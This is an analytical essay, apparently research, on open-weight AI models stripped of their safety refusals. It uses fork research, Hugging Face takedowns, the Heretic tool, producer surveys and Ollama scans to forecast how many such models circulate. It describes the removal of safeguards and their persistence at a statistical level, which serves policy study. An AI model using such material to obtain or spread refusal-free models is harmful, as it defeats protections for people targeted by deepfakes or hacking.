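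Deepfakes have brought more outside pressure on Hugging Face. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools that run on the company's site. Seven would undress a woman in a picture in response to a simple request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, cited the same findings in a letter to the company (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

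Hugging Face may also enforce its rules differently under its new owner. Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it was buying the company for $12.9 billion. *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the Nvidia chief executive's promise to let developers choose their own models, software and hardware. He was talking about competition, and the promise is compatible with either stricter or looser moderation.

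### Whether takedowns work

Some people, including the researchers at 10a Labs, think takedowns fail because copies remain, and the archives of image models support this view. Anyone who knows where to look can still get a model if one copy survives.

Others think takedowns succeed because they make a program or model harder to develop, find and use. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everyone without restriction was different. Suppose 1,000 people a month download a model from a popular site. If the site deletes it and only 150 people a month find and download an archived copy, downloads fall by 85% even though the model is still fully available.

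Some of the best evidence for this second view comes from 10a Labs itself. Its researchers linked the growth in applications to Ollama and wrote that, in practical terms, a model is not available to application developers "at scale" until someone has compressed and mirrored it. If that is right, removing a stripped model from Ollama's library would reduce its use even if every copy on Hugging Face survived.

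Both sides can be right about the same takedown, because copies can persist while use falls. A takedown can also threaten software's survival by disrupting its development. Yuzu's users lost a team that was still improving the program, and youtube-dl's developers nearly lost the place where they worked together. A finished model has no team still improving it, so deleting it can only make that model harder to find and run. Deletion might also discourage the model's producer from removing the safeguards from the next base model, but none of these cases provides evidence on that. The 5,000 archived deepfake models predated Civitai's ban, and nobody seems to have counted the ones made after it.

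A few famous cases can show that something is possible, such as people copying a banned program hundreds of times within days, but not how often it happens. youtube-dl became famous because its removal caused an outcry, and takedowns that nobody protests rarely get written about. A fairer test would take a random sample of GitHub's published takedown notices and look for the programs a year later. For models, the most useful evidence would be download counts for the original and all its copies before and after a removal, which Hugging Face could partly supply from its own logs.

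CivArchive's public figures don't show whether models become more popular after a ban. Its models average about 23,000 downloads each, compared with 1,500 on Civitai, but CivArchive takes its information about models from other sites, so its totals may include downloads from before a ban.

According to the NPR report that WYSU republished, Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available in case sites like Hugging Face take down models with their safeguards removed. Anyone who can get both the tool and the base model can replace a deleted copy, sometimes within minutes.

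## Testing the predictions: where models behave like forks and where they do not

Replacing a deleted model is much easier than continuing an emulator such as Yuzu, because continuing the emulator required a new team. Because of differences like this, only some findings about forks apply to models with their safeguards removed. The table lists six findings with a verdict on each.

| Prediction from fork research | Does it hold for stripped models? | Confidence |
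|---|---|---|
| Most copies attract no one | Yes | High |
| Cheaper forking raises attempts more than lasting successes | Attempts rose; too early to judge successes | Low |
| Forks arise where the original's developers refuse what some users want | Yes, though this says little about which models people strip | High for the motive |
| Few forks merge back | Yes, for a different reason | High |
| Forks die when upkeep stops | No for the models, perhaps for their producers' output | High for models, low for producers |
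| Forks can outlive the original | Yes for availability; it hardly applies to development | Moderate |

### Attention, attempts and motives

Only 0.2% of the GitHub forks that Zhou and colleagues counted had three or more stars. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models, which had an average of 15,461 downloads each. That average overstates the popularity of stripped models, because ten models had 47% of the downloads and most of those ten were ordinary releases that nobody had stripped. Without them, the average is about 8,100. Likes were much rarer than downloads. The average model had seven, and fewer than 1% had more than 100. Sokhansanj's narrower count was also top-heavy.

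The typical stripped model may still do somewhat better than the typical fork, because many people fork a project on GitHub just to store a small change, while producers upload finished models for other people to run. Stars and downloads are too different to compare directly, so we can't use them to tell how large any difference is.

The prediction that easier forking leads to more forks is less certain, even for software. Zhou and colleagues argued that GitHub had made hard forks easier to start because developers no longer had to set up a repository and find a new name first. They expected more hard forks as a result, but they had no comparable count from before GitHub, so they could not measure the change.

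Heretic provides a better test because it suddenly reduced the skill needed to remove refusals. According to 10a Labs, the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055 after its release. That works out to about 29 new producers a month before Heretic and 92 a month afterwards. The monthly number of original models nearly quadrupled.

People who used Heretic were less likely to stop at one model than people who used fine-tuning. This is weak evidence against the prediction that easier forking mostly produces failed attempts, which implies that Heretic would bring in many people who made one model and left. It is weak because Heretic's users had been active for about four months at most, and someone who publishes five models in a fortnight may still quit soon afterwards.

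It is also unclear how many of the newcomers used Heretic. Producers made about 1,520 originals in those months, and roughly 54% of these models carried the Heretic label. At 4.6 models per user, that is only about 180 people, while the number of producers grew by about 415. The other producers either used another method or didn't say what they had used.

It is unclear whether the extra supply of stripped models has increased their use, because the number of applications built on them was already growing quickly before Heretic appeared.

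The prediction about motives is almost true by definition, because anyone who deliberately strips a model of its refusals wants something the original developer declined to provide. It would be more informative to know whether people prefer to strip the strictest models.

People who remove safeguards seem to prefer the most popular models. In 10a Labs' survey, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for about 30% of the repositories, and ten model families account for three quarters of the originals and compressed copies. Llama and Qwen have similar shares even though the larger Qwen models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested already complied with about a fifth of dangerous biology requests, while most of the Llama models refused nearly all of them. 10a Labs attributes Qwen's rise to its wide availability. Individual producers have different preferences, with huihui-ai taking 61% of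 its base models from Chinese developers and MuXodious taking 83% from Western ones.

Stripped models also arise differently from most forks. Because many hard forks begin as rejected contributions, some of the maintainers Zhou and colleagues interviewed tried to prevent them by answering reports promptly and accepting more features. A model developer's only comparable option is to train the next model to refuse less. Makers label so many uncensored models for role-play and fiction that allowing more adult fiction might remove much of the reason for making them, but it would not reduce demand from people who want help with hacking.

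Few forks merge back, and the same is true of stripped models. Zhou and colleagues' table implies that about 6% of hard forks ever sent changes to the original, although their method excluded forks that sent back 30% or more of their work. None of the surveys of stripped models reports a model's developer adopting a stripped version.

The reasons differ, however. Fork owners often said they would like to exchange code but found it too much work once the two versions had diverged. With a stripped model, the change is one the original developer decided against. A developer that changed its mind would adjust its own training and would not need a hobbyist's edited weights. The developer might loosen its model's refusals because stripped models were popular, which would be a kind of merging back, but lineage records would not show it.

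### Why an abandoned model keeps working

Wheeler expected most forks to die because they take effort to maintain. A program needs maintenance because the software around it keeps changing and people keep finding security holes.

Suppose a fork of a file-unpacking library and a stripped model both lose their only maintainer. Three years later, the library may have a known security hole and fail to build with current tools, so its users have to repair it or switch to another. The model's weights will not have changed, so it will still give the same kind of answers when run in the same program with the same settings.

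A stripped model needs a program to run it, called a runtime, which somebody has to maintain. The developers of Ollama and similar runtimes do this work for thousands of models at once, so the producer of a stripped model benefits without contributing. The owner of a software fork, by contrast, has to maintain the fork's own code.

A model with its safeguards removed can remain usable after its producer stops working on it, even if the only copy is a single file on one person's disk.

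A model does lose standing as newer ones appear. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, measured this using 108,514 papers that cited one of 62 language models. An AI classifier separated papers that used a model for research from those that only mentioned it. Use of most of the models rose after release and then fell.

Newer models rise and fall in popularity faster. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about a year and a half, though the 2023 estimate relies on only three years of data. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, and this lifespan was about 23% shorter with each later release year. Release year mattered much more than a model's size or design, which suggests that newer competitors end a model's popularity.

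A stripped model competes with the same models as its original, and also with stripped versions of those models. A producer who wants to keep an audience therefore has to repeat the removal on each important new base model. This is the closest equivalent to maintaining a fork, but a stripped model doesn't get worse when the work stops, as a fork does. Its users only miss out on something better.

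### Whether producers keep up

If repeating the work is a burden, many producers should stop after their first model. At first glance they do, since 61% of the producers in 10a Labs' survey had published only one. The 22 most active producers made 31% of the originals, and the 390 or so in between made about half, an average of 4.5 each. This looks similar to open-source software, where a few people do most of the work and many others contribute only once.

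But a producer with one model has not necessarily quit. About 39% of the producers first appeared in the last four and a half months of the survey, some presumably only weeks before it ended. Some of these people will have published a second model since. The same censoring problem affects young forks.

A large output doesn't prove that a producer is keeping up with new releases, either. MuXodious removed the safeguards from models in 72 families in 79 days, nearly one family a day, and must have worked through older models as well as any new ones. Better evidence comes from SicariusSicariiStuff, who has been fine-tuning models on examples without refusals since January 2024, nearly two years before Heretic came out. But one producer can't show how common such persistence is.

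A proper test would list the producers who removed the safeguards from a popular model in, say, early 2025 and check how many of them did the same to its successor. 10a Labs has the upload dates to do this but did not publish such a comparison. Fork research's predictions about how long producers stay active therefore remain plausible but untested.

### The objection that runtimes change too

One objection is that a model is useful only while something can run it. File formats change, and future runtimes might not read today's files. If so, an abandoned model would eventually stop working, as an abandoned program does, but more slowly.

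The best evidence on this comes from *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for Ollama servers that anyone could reach. It found 152,137 addresses and recorded the models each one offered and the version of Ollama it ran.

Many of these servers ran very old software. The most common version over the whole year was 0.1.33, which dates from 2024. For each of five security flaws, Xu and colleagues also rechecked the addresses running a version from before the repair at the end of the year. Between 0.4% and 2.9% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Some of those that disappeared may have upgraded and moved to a new address, so the true upgrade rate could be higher.

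When a new version of a runtime drops an old format, people who never upgrade can keep running their old models. Older models also remain in circulation, and Llama 3 and Mistral appeared on 360 of the 362 days that the scans covered. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that outdated automatic software was still loading models from before 2023. This shows that the files still load, though it is poor evidence that anybody wants these models.

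If a format becomes obsolete, someone can convert the model's full-precision version to a newer one. That takes far less work than repairing a program, and redistributors such as mradermacher already do it on request. A model that exists only as a compressed copy in an old format would be more likely to become unusable.

The objection is right about security. Version 0.1.33 came out just before developers fixed a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the server. Someone who keeps an old runtime to avoid trouble with an old model also keeps that runtime's security holes. The runtime now needs the upkeep instead of the model, and neglecting it can be dangerous long before it makes the model unusable.

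These servers are not typical, because their owners had left them open to the public, often by following careless instructions. Careful owners probably upgrade more often. The scans also covered models of every kind, and Xu and colleagues did not report on stripped models separately.

### Outliving the original

On GitHub, almost half of the hard forks outlived an original project that was active when they began. This comparison makes little sense for model development, because a stripped model has no continuing development of the original to outlast. Meta, for example, releases new models rather than improving the Llama 3 files that people have already downloaded.

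The prediction can hold for availability. A developer may withdraw a base model, and about 5% of the models listed as parents on Hugging Face had disappeared from the site while their derivatives remained. A developer could also stop publishing open weights, leaving people to use its last open model and that model's stripped versions. But most originals stay online, so the original and its stripped versions usually both remain available. This would count as "both continue" in the catalogue of famous forks, although nobody may be working on either.

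### A forecast of new repositories

The survey by 10a Labs supplies enough figures for a simple forecast of how many repositories of stripped models will appear each month:

New repositories a month = originals a month × (1 + copies per original)

After Heretic's release, producers made about 338 originals a month. Over the whole survey, each original had an average of 2.35 compressed copies. Counting each original along with its copies, the forecast is 338 × 3.35, or about 1,130 repositories a month.

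According to 10a Labs, uploads peaked at 879 to 1,077 models a month in early 2026, so the forecast is 5% to 29% too high. 10a Labs doesn't specify which repositories these figures include. They must include compressed copies as well as originals, because three months of originals at that rate would be about as many as the survey found in over two years. They may also include merges and datasets, which made up about 6% of all repositories in the survey. If so, the true gap is slightly larger.

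The most likely cause is that the average of 2.35 copies per original covers the whole period from January 2024. Dividing the peaks by 338 gives 1.6 to 2.2 copies per original for early 2026. Redistributors had little time to convert the newest models. They may also have found many of them less worth converting, since Heretic lets one person produce dozens of similar models.

The ratio of copies to originals must then have been higher in the earlier months. If originals and copies together had averaged 1,000 a month since Heretic's release, they would have averaged about 324 a month before it. Of those, 89 were originals, which leaves 2.6 copies per original. An average over both periods will overestimate future copies if the decline in the ratio continues, and underestimate them if redistributors just haven't copied the recent originals yet.

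The 338 is an average over four and a half months, and the last month of data is incomplete. More importantly, the forecast and the peaks come from the same survey. Their rough agreement shows that the survey's figures are consistent with each other, but it is little evidence of how well the formula would predict a month nobody has counted yet.

Using a wider definition, Lin and colleagues found that new uncensored models rose from 42 a month in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The formula gives only about 300 a month for the period before Heretic. The wider count includes some ordinary releases and much sexual material that 10a Labs' search may have missed, so both figures could be right.

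Their series also shows why extending a trend is risky. It rose from 42 to 872 in 23 months, doubling about every five months. At that pace, there would have been over 4,000 new models a month by March 2026, about four times the highest figure that 10a Labs reports. The curve that Bhandari and colleagues borrowed from citations allows for growth to slow, as it did in the ten largest families that Laufer and colleagues examined. But the curve describes the derivatives of one base model, and the total depends mostly on how many popular base models developers release.

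### How many stripped models are still in use

The number of repositories can only rise unless someone deletes them, so it is a poor guide to how many stripped models people are using. For that, one also needs to know how quickly people abandon them. The simplest assumption is a half-life: the time after which half of the models that were in use no longer are. If producers keep adding models at a steady rate, the number in use will eventually level off at:

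Stock in use = originals a month × half-life in months ÷ ln 2

Dividing the half-life by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the average time a model stays in use. A half-life of six months means an average of 8.7 months, and 338 × 8.7 is about 2,900 models. A half-life of twelve months gives about 5,900 models. The formula leaves out compressed copies because they are the same models in another format.

Both half-lives are assumptions. Nobody has measured one for stripped models.

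The results are also levels the stock would approach over time. A stock of 5,900 is more than the total number of originals 10a Labs had found. The next table starts from zero in January 2024 and applies 10a Labs' production rates, first 89 a month and then 338.

| Date | Half-life of six months | Half-life of twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Early December 2026, if producers kept making 338 a month | 2,500 | 3,700 |
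| Eventual level | 2,900 | 5,900 |

Even these figures are probably too high, because the formula counts every new model as in use at first. If only one in ten ever had regular users, the eventual levels would be 290 and 590.

### Evidence that could fix the half-life

Trišović's study offers some support for a half-life of six to twelve months. It describes recent leading models as staying relevant for one to two years. If that period is a lifespan as the study defines the term, their use falls to half its peak about six to twelve months after the peak, because the fitted curves are symmetrical.

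However, scientists probably stop using a model more slowly than hobbyists do. Their papers may appear long after the work is done, and they have good reason not to change models halfway through a project. The newest models in the study also date from 2023. If lifespans kept shrinking by 23% a year, 2026 models would last less than half as long as 2023 models. Six to twelve months is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit.

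The Ollama scans suggest a much shorter time. Half of the 26,087 model names that Xu and colleagues recorded appeared on 18 days or fewer, and about one in nine appeared on a single day. But a tenth appeared on 182 days or more. A fixed half-life doesn't fit this pattern, because a half-life of 18 days would leave only a tenth of the models after 60 days.

Because the pattern is so uneven, the average is more useful than the median. The scans found 1,797 different model names on the first day and 5,643 on the last. If the number rose steadily in between, each name appeared on an average of about 50 days. At 338 new models a month, a 50-day average would give a stock of only about 570 models.

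This figure is probably too low. More than a fifth of the names were still present on the last day, so the average counts only part of the time they lasted. The scans also miss models run on home computers behind a router, and many people use stripped models this way.

Download counts can't show how long models stay in use, because the one-year filter that Longpre and colleagues used to screen out automatic downloads would make every model appear to fall out of use after exactly one year.

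Xu and colleagues released tables showing how often each model name appeared, which may already allow a better estimate. If the tables are detailed enough, someone could pick out names containing "abliterated", "uncensored" or "dolphin" and compare how long those models lasted with how long others of the same age and size did. The estimate would then be about stripped models, though still only those on exposed servers.

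### How the forecast would change

The next table changes one part of the forecast at a time, or two where a single cause would probably change both. The stock shown is the level eventually reached, assuming an original half-life of six months.

| Scenario | Assumption | New repositories a month | Stock in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 338 originals, 2.35 copies each | 1,130 | 2,900 |
| Heretic stops working on new models | 155 originals | 520 | 1,300 |
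| Removal becomes as hard as before Heretic | 89 originals | 300 | 770 |
| Open releases slow down | 169 originals, half-life doubles to twelve months | 570 | 2,900 |
| mradermacher stops | 1.5 copies each | 850 | 2,900 |

If removal became harder, the number of new originals would fall first. Producers were making 155 a month without a Heretic label, though some of those may have come from Heretic too. The stock would shrink more slowly, taking six months to get halfway to its new level. Existing stripped models might also stay popular for longer, because they would have fewer stripped rivals. Only one person has to succeed with each base model, so a defence could eliminate many duplicate versions while barely reducing the range of base models available without refusals.

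A slowdown in open releases would have two opposite effects on the stock of stripped models in use. Producers would have fewer new models to strip, but the old ones would take longer to look outdated. If the slowdown halved the number of new models to strip and doubled the half-life of stripped ones, the stock would stay the same. Nobody knows whether the two effects would balance exactly, but a fall in uploads after a slowdown would not necessarily mean that fewer people were using stripped models.

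Producers would also take a while to run out of work, because developers have already published more models than most producers have touched.

If mradermacher, the account that made 36% of the compressed copies, stopped and nobody replaced it, the number of new repositories would fall by about a quarter. Other accounts might well replace it, because conversion is largely automatic and several already do it. By comparison, removing Triangle104's copies from the survey lowers the average only slightly.

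In the formula, losing a redistributor has no effect on the stock in use. That is almost certainly wrong, because many people can run only a compressed version, and some would give up if they could not find one. 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the chain because a few accounts make most of the copies, so losing one account could affect many models. Adding this loss of users to the formula would require knowing how many originals have only one compressed copy and how many users would convert a model themselves.

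The half-life affects the size of the stock more than any of these scenarios does. The estimate based on the Ollama scans and the one based on a twelve-month half-life differ by a factor of ten, while even a return to the conditions before Heretic would reduce the stock by a factor of less than four.
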